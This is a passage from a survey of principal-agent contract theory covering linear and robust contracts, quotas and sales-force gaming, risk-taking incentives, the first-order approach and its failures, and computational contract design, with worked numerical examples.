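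Pay that is linear in output itself comes from the continuous-time version, where the agent controls the upward drift of a randomly fluctuating process. Over a very short interval, the process behaves like a coin toss between a small step up and a small step down. Any payment rule for two outcomes can be written as a linear function, so total pay is linear in the final position x. That position is normally distributed around total effort, as in Mirrlees's example, but here a linear contract w = αx + β is optimal for the principal.

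Finding the best slope is simple. With exponential utility and normal noise of variance σ², the contract is worth

αe + β − c(e) − ½rα²σ²

to the agent, where the last term is the cost of bearing risk. The agent chooses effort so that c′(e) = α. Maximising the combined value to the two parties gives

α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″).

If rσ²c″ equals 1, the agent's share of each extra unit of output, α, is one half. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise lowers it to one fifth. When the cost of effort is quadratic, α is also the fraction of the first-best surplus that the parties achieve. In the one-shot model the principal could get as close to the first best as it liked, so much of the surplus can be lost when the agent can watch its own progress.

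Holmstrom and Milgrom attributed the result partly to the agent's many possible strategies, which let it exploit any complicated contract. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, disagrees and attributes it to the model's stationary structure, in which the best incentives from any moment on do not depend on the past. An example that breaks this structure supports his reading. Suppose a risk-neutral agent works for two weeks, pay cannot fall below zero, and each sale is worth $1,000. With the effort cost from the quota example, the best flat commission is 50%, which gives an average profit of $500. The employer can raise this to $531 by paying nothing for a first-week sale and setting the second-week commission at 100% if the agent made a sale in the first week and 50% otherwise. The prospect of the higher commission motivates the agent to work in the first week.

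Linear pay stops the agent from gaming the timing of output, but the agent may have other ways to game linear pay. In 1991 Holmström and Milgrom applied the linear model to an agent with several tasks. If time spent on sales leaves less for protecting the firm's reputation, and nobody can measure reputation, any commission on sales draws effort away from protecting it, and a fixed wage may be best. Holmström's lecture cites Wells Fargo, where branch managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and cost it $185 million in penalties.

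### Linear pay as a guarantee

Carroll's own argument for linear pay does not rely on repeated effort or exponential utility. It assumes that both sides are risk-neutral and that pay cannot fall below zero. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, each with a distribution of output and a cost, but the agent may have others. The principal judges a contract by the lowest average profit it could yield across all sets of actions that include the known ones.

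Suppose the agent receives a share α of output, and one known action produces E on average at cost c. The agent can then be sure of αE − c, so any other action it prefers must bring it at least that much pay. The principal always receives (1 − α)/α times what the agent receives, and so can count on

(1 − α)(αE − c)/α.

This is largest at α = √(c/E), where it equals (√E − √c)².

In the rising example, let low, middling and high output be worth 0, 100 and 200. Suppose the principal knows only that the agent can work hard, at a cost of 20, or do nothing and produce nothing. Hard work produces 125 on average, so the best share to pay the agent is √(20/125), or 40%. The agent can then secure 50 − 20 = 30 on average by working hard. He will choose another action only if it gives him at least as much, which requires average output of at least 75, so the principal is sure of at least 45 on average.

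A bonus for high output guarantees the principal much less than the 40% share does. With a bonus of 80, the agent can secure 16. But the agent might also have a free action that produces high output slightly more than 20% of the time and nothing otherwise. The agent would prefer that action, leaving the principal about 24. No other bonus for high output alone guarantees more than about 25. If hard work and idleness are the only options, however, the 40% share leaves the principal 75, while a bonus of 44.4 induces hard work and leaves 105.

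Carroll proves geometrically that no other contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one. He plots pay against output as a curve. Any action the agent might take gives a point, its average output and average pay, in the region made up of all averages of points on the curve. Among the points that pay the agent at least what it can secure, he finds the one that leaves the principal least. He then draws a straight line that touches the region at that point and lies on or above the whole curve.

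The principal can replace the old contract with this line. The line pays at least as much as the old contract at every output, so the agent can secure at least as much as before. Along the line, the principal's profit rises with the agent's pay, so the principal's worst-case profit is at least as high as before. If the line pays a positive amount at zero output, the principal can subtract that amount at every output without changing incentives.

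Likelihood ratios play no part in this argument, because the principal cannot assign a likelihood to an action it has never thought of. Carroll notes that a principal who knew there were only two actions would go back to paying for the output with the highest likelihood ratio. The result therefore depends on what the principal doesn't know. The proof needs only one unknown action, but that action must be able to be almost anything. The proof would fail if the principal knew that all the agent's options were close to the familiar ones. The result also needs the floor on pay, without which the principal would sell the agent the enterprise for a fixed fee.

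Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that under the worst-case criterion, the principal can raise its guarantee by choosing at random among linear contracts whenever the best linear contract has a positive slope. Employers do not seem to do this. Carroll had suspected that randomising would help, and suggested that real contract writers may want a rule that works tolerably well in many approximate models. He also warned economists not to cite his theorem when they assume linear pay in a model with known actions, because the best slope is generally different there.

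Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust contracting with additive noise*, return to the idea that linear pay is reliable because it gives the same incentive at every output. In their model the agent sees a random shock before choosing effort, like the salesperson who knows how the month is going. They show that such a model, with risk neutrality and a floor on pay, can justify reliable contracts.

### When the agent chooses the risk

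An agent who can change the spread of output can exploit a contract even by acting only once. Under the debt contract from the previous section, the entrepreneur keeps any profit above 183. An entrepreneur sure of a profit of 150 would earn nothing, but by betting it all, double or nothing, on a fair coin toss, could earn 117 half the time. The investor's average return would fall from 150 to 91.5.

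Diamond (1995) showed in *Managerial Incentives* that if the agent has access to every fair gamble and every form of insurance, pay proportional to output costs no more than any other contract that induces effort. When pay is proportional to output, a fair gamble does not change the agent's average pay, so the agent gains nothing by taking one.

Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, studied a more limited choice of risk. A money manager decides whether to work and then picks a portfolio. Average return rises with risk up to an efficient level, then falls. Investors see only the final return, and pay cannot be negative or fall as the return rises. The MLRP excludes this kind of choice because extra risk makes both very good and very bad returns more likely.

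Under the assumption that the first-order approach is valid, they found that a fixed bonus for a return above a cutoff is still among the best contracts. A simple case shows how the cutoff controls risk. Suppose the return is normal with standard deviation σ and average

8 − (σ − 10)²/20 per cent,

so the efficient risk is σ = 10. A manager with a bonus for beating z wants to maximise (average return − z)/σ, which leads to σ = √(20(z − 3)).

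| Cutoff | Risk the manager takes | Average return | Chance of bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3 | 7.3% | 64% |
| 8% | 10 | 8.0% | 50% |
| 12% | 13.4 | 7.4% | 37% |

A cutoff of exactly 8% produces the efficient risk, but the investor also wants a cutoff that a lazy manager will rarely beat. Palomino and Prat found that if a lazy manager can buy only riskless assets, then under mild conditions a single bonus induces both work and efficient risk and leaves the manager no rent. If a lazy manager can gamble too, the two aims conflict. Raising the cutoff hurts the lazy manager proportionally more than the diligent one, but lowering it makes both take less risk, so it is easier to tell them apart.

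When effort matters only slightly and is easy to exert, they show that the manager's risk-taking depends on how fast the average return falls as risk moves away from the efficient level. If it falls steeply, the investor sets the cutoff too high and the manager takes too much risk. If it falls gently, the cutoff is too low and the manager is too cautious. Managers with sophisticated financial instruments can change risk easily, so they should be too cautious. This surprising prediction depends on investors choosing their contracts optimally.

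### Low output as a sign of initiative

Principals sometimes want agents to take more risk. A university would like its researchers to attempt hard problems, which often produce nothing, but a researcher can choose a safe project that is sure to yield a modest paper. *Initiative* (Chade and Swinkels 2025) adds such a project to Holmström's model. Output from the risky project has the MLRP in effort. The safe project needs no effort, and its output is less likely than the risky project's to be very low or very high.

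The agent must now prefer the risky project to the safe one, which requires another constraint. With f_s for the density of output from the safe project and η for the multiplier on the new constraint, the formula becomes

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ s(x, a) − η f_s(x)/f(x, a).

The last term is largest at middling outputs, which are the strongest evidence of the safe project. Low output is evidence of low effort but also of initiative, while high output is evidence of both effort and initiative.

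Suppose the risk-averse agent in the three-outcome example can also choose a safe project that always gives middling output. The best contract from the section on Holmström's formula pays 753 for that output, so the agent would choose the safe project. The table shows the cheapest wages that induce both initiative and hard work. In the last column, the agent also enjoys the safe project, which adds 6 units of utility.

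| Output | No safe project | Safe project | Enjoyable safe project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 119 | 183 | 244 |
| Middling | 753 | 400 | 196 |
| High | 998 | 1,312 | 1,596 |

The safe project raises expected pay from 736 to 767, or to 835 if the agent enjoys it. In the latter case, pay decreases as output rises from low to middling, even though output from the risky project still satisfies the MLRP in effort. Chade and Swinkels assume that the agent cannot throw output away to get the higher wage paid for low output.

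They find that if encouraging initiative also weakens the incentive to work, the principal may have to punish very low output more harshly than before. In general the new contract crosses the old one at most three times, and it pays less for a range of middling outputs. The principal also tends to avoid inducing moderate effort, because rewarding middling output is a good way to induce it but makes the safe project attractive.

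### Quotas in the field

Field studies show that people respond to cutoffs, but their findings differ on whether the response hurts the employer. Quotas and bonuses often run on a company's fiscal year, so gaming should make sales vary with the fiscal year as well as the calendar year. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts*, used American data from 1985 to 1992 and found that manufacturers' sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year, and lower at the beginning, than in the middle. Oyer did not see the pay plans, and company totals cannot separate orders that salespeople shifted in time from orders that extra work produced.

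*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) uses records of individual deals at a leading seller of business software, covering close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople according to *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014). The commission rate rose with the salesperson's sales in the quarter. The blog post *REPOST* (2013) gives a typical schedule, which starts at 2% for sales of $100,000 and reaches 5% at $500,000, 8% at $1 million and 25% at $8 million. If the rate applies to the whole quarter's sales, a salesperson earns $50,000 by selling $500,000 in each of two quarters, but $80,000 by selling $1 million in one and nothing in the other.

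Larkin found that salespeople charged customers significantly less in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal. The mispricing cost the company 6% to 8% of revenue. This figure measures one cost of the scheme but does not show how much less the staff would have sold on a flat commission.

Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir (2013), in *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, viewed quotas more favourably. They followed 348 salespeople at a large office equipment maker from 1999 to 2001. The salespeople earned an average salary of $3,585 a month, plus a 1.5% commission on all sales. They also received $1,500 for each quarterly quota they met in the first three quarters and $4,000 for meeting the annual quota, which happened about half the time. Sales beyond the annual quota earned an extra 3%.

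Effort was not recorded, so they inferred it from how sales changed with a salesperson's distance from the quota. They then estimated a model in which salespeople plan ahead. The bonuses raised productivity in every group of salespeople. Quarterly bonuses helped weak performers most, by keeping the annual quota within reach, and the extra commission kept the best performers working after they had met the quota.

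The details of the plan probably explain much of the disagreement. Bonuses made up only about a tenth of the pay of someone who met every quota, and commission gave staff a reason to sell at every point. The company also based new quotas on group results, so a good year did not lead to a harder target for an individual salesperson. Chung and colleagues contrast this with a 2011 study by Misra and Nair, in which quotas reduced performance at a company that capped commissions and raised quotas after good results. Chung and colleagues also report Steenburgh's 2008 finding, from individual sales records, that the extra effort outweighed the shifting of orders, though totals for a whole sales force could suggest the opposite.

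People who set targets for others can also game their own. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, examined sales managers at 244 firms, who have quotas of their own. A manager just short of the quota gains by keeping a poor performer and lowering that person's target. Benson estimated that this motive explained 13% to 15% of quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

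Randomised evidence is scarcer. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2020) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to receive sales bonuses either after meeting the target or in advance, to be repaid if they missed it. Paying in advance appeared to have substantial negative effects, though the estimates were imprecise. Behavioural economists had expected the threat of a loss to motivate people more. Pierce and colleagues attribute the negative effects partly to a stronger incentive to game.

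### Testing the property on data

A principal cannot observe effort, but it can learn about the likelihood ratio by trying two contracts. If they induce different efforts, the principal can estimate the ratio by dividing the frequency of each output under one contract by its frequency under the other. In *A/B Contracts* (2022), George Georgiadis and Michael Powell showed that the principal can also use such an experiment to learn how to improve its current contract, if it knows how the agent values money.

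The idea works for small changes when effort is a single number. Let g_A and g_B be the output frequencies under the current contract A and the trial contract B, and let v_A and v_B be the agent's utility from pay. The difference g_B − g_A is then proportional to f_a, the effect of effort on the density. The added incentive from any contract C is also proportional to the sum of (v_C − v_A)f_a over outputs. The effect of C on effort, as a fraction of the effect of B, is therefore

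Σ(v_C − v_A)(g_B − g_A) ÷ Σ(v_B − v_A)(g_B − g_A),

and the principal can compute this without ever trying C.

For example, suppose low, medium and high output are again worth 0, 100 and 200, and the agent is risk-neutral. The first two rows show the experiment, and the third shows the prediction.

| Contract: pay for low, middling, high | Frequencies | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0, 40, 60 | 0.350, 0.325, 0.325 | 65.0 |
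| B: 0, 40, 80 | 0.320, 0.330, 0.350 | 61.8 |
| C: 0, 20, 80 | 0.326, 0.329, 0.345 | 67.7 |

Contract B raises output but lowers profit, so a principal who compared only A and B would keep A. In the experiment, however, effort barely changes how often output is middling, so pay for middling output is mostly wasted. C achieves 80% of B's effect on effort at much lower cost. An agent who kept the same effort would earn as much under C as under A.

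The ratios of B's frequencies to A's are 0.91, 1.02 and 1.08, which is consistent with the MLRP. But with 1,000 observations of each contract, chance alone would typically move each difference in frequency by about 0.02, enough to reverse the order of the last two ratios. Confirming the MLRP takes far more data than finding that one contract produces more than another.

Jutta Roosen and David Hennessy noted in 2004 that economists routinely assumed the MLRP but had not tested it. They developed a statistical test and found that data from agricultural production experiments supported the assumption. Researchers set the inputs in such experiments, so the result concerns the technology of farming. It does not show that the property would hold if the farmer could watch the crop, choose its riskiness or move part of the harvest into next year's accounts.

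## Contracts that must also deter large changes in effort, 2015 to 2026

In a 1975 paper, Mirrlees showed that the first-order approach can fail and proposed adding a constraint for each distant effort that the agent likes as much as the intended one. Economists call these no-jump constraints. It is hard to know which efforts to include, because that depends on a contract the principal has not yet found.

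If the principal is risk-neutral, pay at each output then depends on one term for small changes in effort and one for each distant rival âⱼ:

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ s(x, a) + Σⱼ μⱼ [1 − f(x, âⱼ)/f(x, a)].

Holmström's formula keeps the score s and drops the sum.

Sometimes the first-order approach fails on only one side of the optimum. In Mirrlees's counterexample, the agent jumps to a distant choice only if the bonus w rises above its optimal value of 1. At slightly lower bonuses, the first-order condition correctly identifies the agent's choice. *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs* (Bai, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds the restrictions that w is at most 1 and that the agent's choice is at least 0.5. The true optimum then solves the first-order problem. The paper extends this idea to a large class of principal-agent problems with finitely many outputs. The right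 restriction depends on where the optimum is, so the method is better suited to describing an optimum than to finding one.

### One rival effort level

Ke and Ryan look for conditions under which a single rival effort â is enough. Their formula for a risk-neutral principal is

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + δ[1 − f(x, â)/f(x, a)],

with pay at the minimum wage wherever the formula would put it lower. This is the formula for a model with only two effort levels. It also contains Holmström's formula as a limiting case. As â approaches a, the bracket divided by a − â approaches the score, so δ(a − â) takes the place of μ.

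The need to deter an effort level far from the one the principal wants can change the shape of the contract. Ke and Ryan adapt Holmström's repairman example so that effort a can take any value from 0.1 to 0.5. Effort costs the agent 1 − (a − 1/2)², which rises with a at a decreasing rate. The agent's utility from pay w is 2√w, its reservation utility is 0, and the principal wants an effort of 0.5.

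The first-order approach gives a flat wage of 1/4. At an effort of 0.5 the marginal cost of effort is zero, so a flat wage satisfies the condition that small changes do not help. The agent would respond by choosing an effort of 0.1. Ke and Ryan's contract uses the rival effort 0.146 and pays

w(x) = [1/2 + (1/16)(1 − 3.41e^(−4.83x))]².

| Effort | Agent's utility, flat wage | Agent's utility, one-rival contract |
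|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.160 | −0.003 |
| 0.146 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.040 | −0.009 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Average pay is 0.254, compared with 0.25 if the principal could observe effort. Pay is 0.12 if the machine breaks down at once and 0.30 if it runs for its average time, but it never goes above 0.32. In Holmström's contract for the repairman, pay kept rising with running time because the score did. Here the principal only has to tell an effort of 0.5 from an effort of 0.146. A running time of 1 is about 37 times as likely under the higher effort, so a longer run can add little to pay.

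Ke and Ryan claim a much stronger result. If output can take any value in an interval, their theorem states, the MLRP always leads to this formula with an easier rival effort, and so to pay that never falls as output rises. They assume that every output is possible at every effort, that the best contract leaves the agent at its reservation utility, that some other effort tempts the agent, and that some technical conditions hold. They do not need the CDFC or any other guarantee that the first-order approach is valid. The earlier counterexamples to rising pay had finitely many outputs. Ke and Ryan attribute the difference to the greater freedom a principal has to fit pay to the evidence when there is a continuum of outputs. Their proof moves small amounts of pay from some outputs to others, and two or three outputs are too few for this.

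The theorem is false in that generality. In the earlier example with four outputs, the agent is indifferent between medium, low and high effort, and the best contract pays 789 for the third output and 734 for the fourth. Spreading each output evenly over a narrow band makes output continuous. All outputs in a band have the same likelihood ratios, so the best contract pays a risk-averse agent the same wage throughout the band. The MLRP still holds, and pay still falls from 789 in the third band to 734 in the fourth.

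Two small changes bring this example within Ke and Ryan's assumptions. One smooths the jumps in the density between bands, which barely changes the wages. The other adds intermediate effort levels that are too costly for the agent ever to choose. The gap in the proof is a step that moves pay between outputs to change one quantity while keeping three averages fixed. Those averages determine the quantity, so it cannot change.

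As in Grossman and Hart's model, whether pay can fall as output rises therefore depends on whether a harder effort tempts the agent, not on the number of outputs. Under the MLRP, only the term for a harder effort can fall as output rises. The one-rival formula is correct when the only binding temptation is a single easier effort, as it is for the repairman.

### Signals that detect the right deviation

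The rival effort also determines which extra signals the principal should use. Holmström's informativeness principle concerns signals that help to distinguish the intended effort from slightly different efforts. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* gives conditions under which such signals have no value. Suppose effort is measured by its cost to the agent and the principal wants the highest effort. If the MLRP holds and F(x, a) is concave in effort at every output (the reverse of the CDFC), the only binding temptation is to make no effort. A signal that detects slightly lower effort but not zero effort is then useless to the principal. This case also justifies models with only two effort levels.

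Returns to effort rarely increase everywhere, so the principal usually doesn't know in advance which other effort would tempt the agent most. The paper therefore calls a signal globally informative if it helps distinguish the intended effort from every other effort. Formally, for each other effort there must be some output at which the likelihood ratio between that effort and the intended one varies with the signal. The definition doesn't require efforts to be ordered, so it also applies to choices such as which project to pursue or whom to hire.

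A globally informative signal is valuable if exactly one incentive constraint binds, but it may not be if several bind.

For example, suppose an agent can work, at a cost of 1, or shirk in either of two ways at no cost. The principal observes output and a report that is either A or B.

| | High output, report A | High output, report B | Low output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Neglect customers | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
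| Neglect equipment | 1/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 |

After low output, A and B are equally likely whatever the agent did. After high output, report B is evidence that the agent did not neglect customers, and report A is evidence that the agent did not neglect equipment. The report therefore helps to distinguish work from each kind of shirking, but pay under the best contract does not depend on it. If the agent's utility is √w and its reservation utility is 10, the principal pays 225 for high output and 49 for low output, whatever the report. Paying more after report B would make neglecting customers less attractive but neglecting equipment more attractive by the same amount.

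This depends on the two temptations being exactly equal. If neglecting equipment costs the agent 0.1, neglecting customers becomes the stronger temptation, and the principal should pay 231 after high output with report B, 207 after high output with report A, and 52 after low output. Average pay falls from 137 to 135.5.

The paper proves that such balances are exceptional. If the principal cannot reach the first best, a globally informative signal is worthless only for a measure-zero set of effort costs and probabilities, so almost any small change in them makes the signal valuable. Conversely, a signal that fails to distinguish the intended effort from even one other effort is worthless for a range of effort costs. Global informativeness is therefore the weakest condition that guarantees a signal has value, apart from these exceptions, without assumptions about the agent's costs.

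The theorem assumes finitely many efforts and outputs, and its wages are never at a floor. As the work on limited liability showed, a binding floor can make even an informative signal useless. The theorem also does not give the size of the benefit, which is about 1% of pay in this example.

### When the agent has a good alternative

The principal can ignore effort levels far from the intended one if the agent would lose enough by choosing them. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, find that this is usually true when the agent has a good enough alternative to the contract. In their model the principal is risk-neutral and pay cannot be negative.

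Their main example measures effort by the average output it produces. Output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the efforts they consider are around $100,000. The agent has $50,000 of its own and logarithmic utility, and effort a, in thousands of dollars, reduces its utility by a²/30,000. The agent's reservation wage is the certain payment that would be just as good as its alternative to the contract. The first-order approach fails at a reservation wage of −$1,000 but is valid at every positive reservation wage they show, up to $50,000. They find the same pattern when output is Poisson and when the agent has constant absolute risk aversion.

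The failure at −$1,000 occurs because an agent that makes no effort has no effort cost and cannot receive negative pay, so it is always at least as well off as with its initial wealth alone. If a contract leaves a hard-working agent worse off than that, the agent will prefer not to work.

When the first-order approach is valid, the best contract in this example is like the stock option described earlier. It pays nothing up to some level of output, and above that level pay rises in a straight line with output. The table shows what the approach gives if the principal wants an effort of $100,000.

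| Reservation wage | Output at which pay starts | Chance of no pay if the agent works | Value of the contract to an agent that makes no effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$2,100 | $100,000 | 50% | $400 |
| $9,000 | $50,000 | 16% | $2,300 |
| $42,000 | $0 | 2% | $13,400 |

Under the first contract, working would leave the agent $2,100 worse off than having no contract, so it prefers to do nothing and hope for a lucky payment, a chance worth $400 to it. Under the other two contracts, the agent does best by working as intended. Raising the reservation wage forces the principal to pay more at ordinary outputs, so pay starts at a lower output. This increases the reward for hard work more than the reward for idleness.

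Azevedo and Wolff prove that, for any given intended effort, the first-order approach is valid whenever reservation utility is high enough. As reservation utility rises, an ordinary payment becomes worth much more to the agent than no payment. If the chance of no pay stayed substantial, reducing it through extra effort would be so valuable that the agent would work harder than intended. The contract must leave the agent no reason to change effort slightly, so the chance of no pay must shrink towards zero.

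Increasing returns to effort come from the corner in the contract where pay starts. Once this corner is far below the outputs the agent is likely to produce, the increasing marginal cost of effort outweighs any remaining increasing returns from pay. The agent's expected utility is then concave in effort, so the first-order approach is valid.

The Rogerson and Jewitt conditions guarantee that the first-order approach is valid for every reservation utility, so they have to exclude this example. Azevedo and Wolff's weaker guarantee requires a high enough reservation utility, but they do not say how high, and the required level may differ for each intended effort.

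Their theorem also requires stricter assumptions than the paper's title suggests. The score must rise strictly with output and take every value from minus infinity to infinity. Output must be able to take any value, however low, and at very low outputs the density must be convex in effort. Utility must have no upper limit, and the function ω that converts the right side of Holmström's formula into utility must be strictly concave, with zω′(z) approaching a finite limit as z grows.

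Logarithmic utility is the only utility function with constant relative risk aversion that satisfies the conditions on utility. If risk aversion is lower than for the logarithm, zω′(z) grows without limit, and if it is higher, utility has an upper limit. Constant absolute risk aversion also gives utility an upper limit. For these functions, the case for the first-order approach rests on numerical examples, as it does for exponential and Poisson output, which cannot go below zero. The approach worked in nearly all of Azevedo and Wolff's examples with such output, but they leave open whether the theorem is true for it.

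A rising score matters more. For a Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal but has fatter tails, the score is

s(x, a) = (ν + 1)(x − a)/[νσ² + (x − a)²],

where ν measures how thin the tails are. The score rises near the middle of the distribution and returns to zero in both tails, so the MLRP fails. In Azevedo and Wolff's example, with σ = $20,000 and ν = 1.15, the strongest evidence of effort is an output about $21,000 above average. Anything higher is more likely to be luck. The first-order approach then fails at every reservation wage that leaves the principal a profit.

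When the approach fails, they first solve for the contract with the score term alone. They then find the effort the agent would most like to switch to, add a term for that effort and solve again, repeating until the agent no longer gains by switching. Each example they timed took 3 to 14 milliseconds. The procedure can get stuck, so they back it up with a slower method that divides outputs and efforts into a grid and is guaranteed to find the best contract on that grid.

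### A capped bonus when distant efforts tempt

Suppose that both sides are risk-neutral, no bonus can exceed a cap M, and the principal can set the agent's salary freely. The principal can recover the average bonus by paying a lower salary, so it needs the bonus only to provide a strong incentive. The incentive to work slightly harder is the bonus at each output times f_a, summed over outputs. This sum is largest when the principal pays M wherever the score is positive and nothing where it is negative. The first-order approach therefore always puts the cutoff at a score of zero.

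Chi and Olsen (2025), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts With Bonus Caps*, show that this kind of contract can be best even when the first-order approach is invalid. If the signal has what they call the monotone likelihood ratio transformation property, the best contract pays the maximum bonus when the signal's likelihood ratio, here the score, exceeds a cutoff, which need not be zero.

A principal that worries mainly about agents giving up may prefer a bonus cutoff below the average output of a diligent agent. Suppose output is normally distributed around effort with a standard deviation of 1, and the intended effort is 2. The score is then zero at an output of 2. With the cutoff there, a diligent agent earns the bonus 50% of the time and an idle one 2% of the time. With a cutoff of 1, the chances are 84% and 16%. At the lower cutoff, an agent who gives up loses 68% of the bonus on average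 instead of 48%, but the reward for a small increase in effort is about two-fifths smaller.

Bonuses are naturally capped when the parties cannot rely on a court, because the principal will pay a promised bonus only if it would lose more in future business by breaking the promise. Chi and Olsen (2018), in *Relational Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, study this case first and compare their result with Jonathan Levin's 2003 model, which used the first-order approach. Both models give a fixed bonus for performance above a cutoff, but the cutoffs can differ. Chi and Olsen also apply their result to law enforcement.

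### Effort that raises the lowest possible output

The first-order approach can also exclude the best contract when no large change in effort would tempt the agent. In the earlier example with uniform noise, higher effort raised the lowest possible output, and the principal reached the first best with a jump in pay at that output. *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* (Jiang 2025) shows that the first-order approach rules out contracts of this kind.

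In Jiang's counterexample, output is effort plus exponential noise with mean 1, so output is never below effort. Effort a costs the agent a²/2, and the agent's reservation utility is 1. Both sides are risk-neutral, and pay cannot be negative. The output distributions have the MLRP. The likelihood ratio between two efforts jumps once, at the lowest output that the higher effort can produce, and is constant on either side.

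Average output is a + 1, so the first-best effort maximises a + 1 − a²/2, which gives a = 1. Suppose the principal pays 1.5 if output is at least 1 and nothing otherwise. An agent who chooses effort of at least 1 always earns the bonus, and one who chooses a lower effort a earns it with probability e^(−(1−a)).

| Effort | Chance of bonus | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.78 |
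| 0.9 | 90% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 0.38 |

The agent chooses an effort of 1 and gets exactly its reservation utility. The principal gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, the first-best payoff, so no contract can do better.

The agent's payoff has a single peak, at an effort of 1, where the curve has a kink. The payoff rises at a rate of 0.5 per unit of effort just below that point and falls at a rate of 1 just above it. Its slope is never zero there, so the contract violates the zero-slope condition that the first-order approach substitutes for the incentive constraint.

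No other bonus satisfies that condition. Suppose the bonus is b for output of at least q. If q is below the agent's effort, the agent is certain to get the bonus and would gain by working less. If q is above the effort, the condition requires be^(−(q−a)) = a, so the agent's payoff is a − a²/2, which is at most 0.5. The agent will not sign for less than 1.

A principal that relied on the first-order approach would therefore reject bonuses and choose another contract, such as a share of output. The best linear contract pays the agent 73% of output, induces an effort of 0.73 and leaves the principal 0.464, about 7% less than the bonus does. Jiang warns that the approach could bias comparisons between commissions and bonuses for sales staff. Oyer's theory of sales quotas allowed effort to raise the lowest possible level of sales and used the first-order approach without giving conditions under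 which it was valid.

When both sides are risk-neutral, the principal's profit is average output minus c(a) minus the agent's expected utility U, so the contract affects profit only through a and U. Jiang's alternative is therefore to look for the best pair of a and U first, and then for a contract that produces it.

The highest score at effort a, written S(a), limits which pairs are possible. The agent must not gain by working slightly less, so the extra pay it would lose, ∫ w f_a dx, must be at least c′(a). Since pay is never negative, this loss is at most S(a) times average pay, and average pay is c(a) + U. Every possible pair with positive effort therefore satisfies

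S(a)[c(a) + U] ≥ c′(a).

This is why Demougin and Fluet reward only the signal with the highest score, and why the least the principal can pay on average is c′(a)/S(a).

Jiang's procedure maximises average output minus c(a) minus U over all pairs of effort a and utility U that satisfy this inequality. If a contract produces the resulting pair, that contract is the best one. In the exponential example, S(a) is 1, and the inequality holds for every effort when U is at least 1. The best pair is therefore the first-best effort of 1 and a utility of 1, which the bonus of 1.5 produces.

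A Pareto distribution gives an example in which the principal cannot reach the first best. The density is 2a²/x³ for outputs of at least a, so average output is 2a. Effort costs a³ and the reservation utility is 0. The highest score is 2/a, so the inequality becomes U ≥ a³/2, and the principal maximises 2a − a³ − a³/2. This gives an effort of 2/3 and leaves the agent a utility of 4/27, or about 0.15. A bonus of 4/9 for an output of at least 2/3 produces this effort and utility. The principal's profit is 0.89, compared with 1.09 if it could observe effort, when it would ask for an effort of 0.82.

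Ke and Ryan show that the optimal contract for a risk-averse agent can also be a single bonus when output follows a Pareto distribution. In their example, the agent's utility from pay is 2√w, effort a lies between 1/2 and 1 and reduces utility by 3a, and the reservation utility is −1. To induce an effort of 1, the principal pays 1 for output of at least 1 and nothing otherwise. The agent is indifferent between efforts of 1/2 and 1 and does worse with any effort in between. Output below 1 is possible only if effort was below 1, while every output above 1 is equally good evidence of an effort of 1. The principal therefore has no reason to vary pay above the cutoff, even though contracts for risk-averse agents usually have many different wages.

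Jiang also derives conditions under which a quota with a bonus is the best contract for risk-neutral parties. In the simplest case, the quota is the lowest output that the intended effort a* can produce. With U for the utility the agent gets at that effort, the bonus works if, for every lower effort a, the chance of reaching the quota is at most

[c(a) + U]/[c(a*) + U].

Otherwise the agent would gain by working less and hoping to earn the bonus anyway. A similar test applies to quotas above the lowest possible output. Together, the two tests cover every case in which a bonus solves both the true problem and its first-order version. They do not require the MLRP or the CDFC, because they use only the highest score and the chance of reaching the quota.

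The method succeeds only if some contract produces the best pair, as one does for a risk-neutral version of Holmström's repairman with an effort cost of a² and a reservation utility of 0. The exponential score has no upper limit, so the inequality excludes nothing and the best pair is the first best, an effort of 1/2 with a utility of 0. The principal can reach it by paying 1.85 if the machine runs for at least 1 unit of time and nothing otherwise. At an effort of 1/2, the agent earns the bonus 14% of the time, which just covers the cost of the effort. At any other positive effort, the expected bonus is less than the cost. The agent is therefore indifferent between an effort of 1/2 and no effort, and Jiang assumes that an indifferent agent makes the choice the principal prefers.

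## Contracts as algorithms and as statistical tests, 2016 to 2026

If there are finitely many efforts and outputs, both sides are risk-neutral and pay cannot fall below zero, a computer can easily find the best contract by following Grossman and Hart's two steps, with one linear programme per effort level. But the best contract can be a strange pay schedule that few employers would offer. Computer scientists have therefore asked how much a principal loses by using a simple contract instead, usually measuring the worst-case loss over all possible outputs, probabilities and effort costs.

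### Welfare lost to hidden effort

*The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem* (Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues, 2010) measures the inefficiency of the second best as the ratio of the highest welfare any effort can produce to the welfare from the effort the principal chooses to induce. Welfare is expected output minus the cost of effort, regardless of how the principal and agent divide it. If the MLRP holds and welfare never falls as effort rises, the ratio is at most the number of effort levels, and it can come arbitrarily close to that number.

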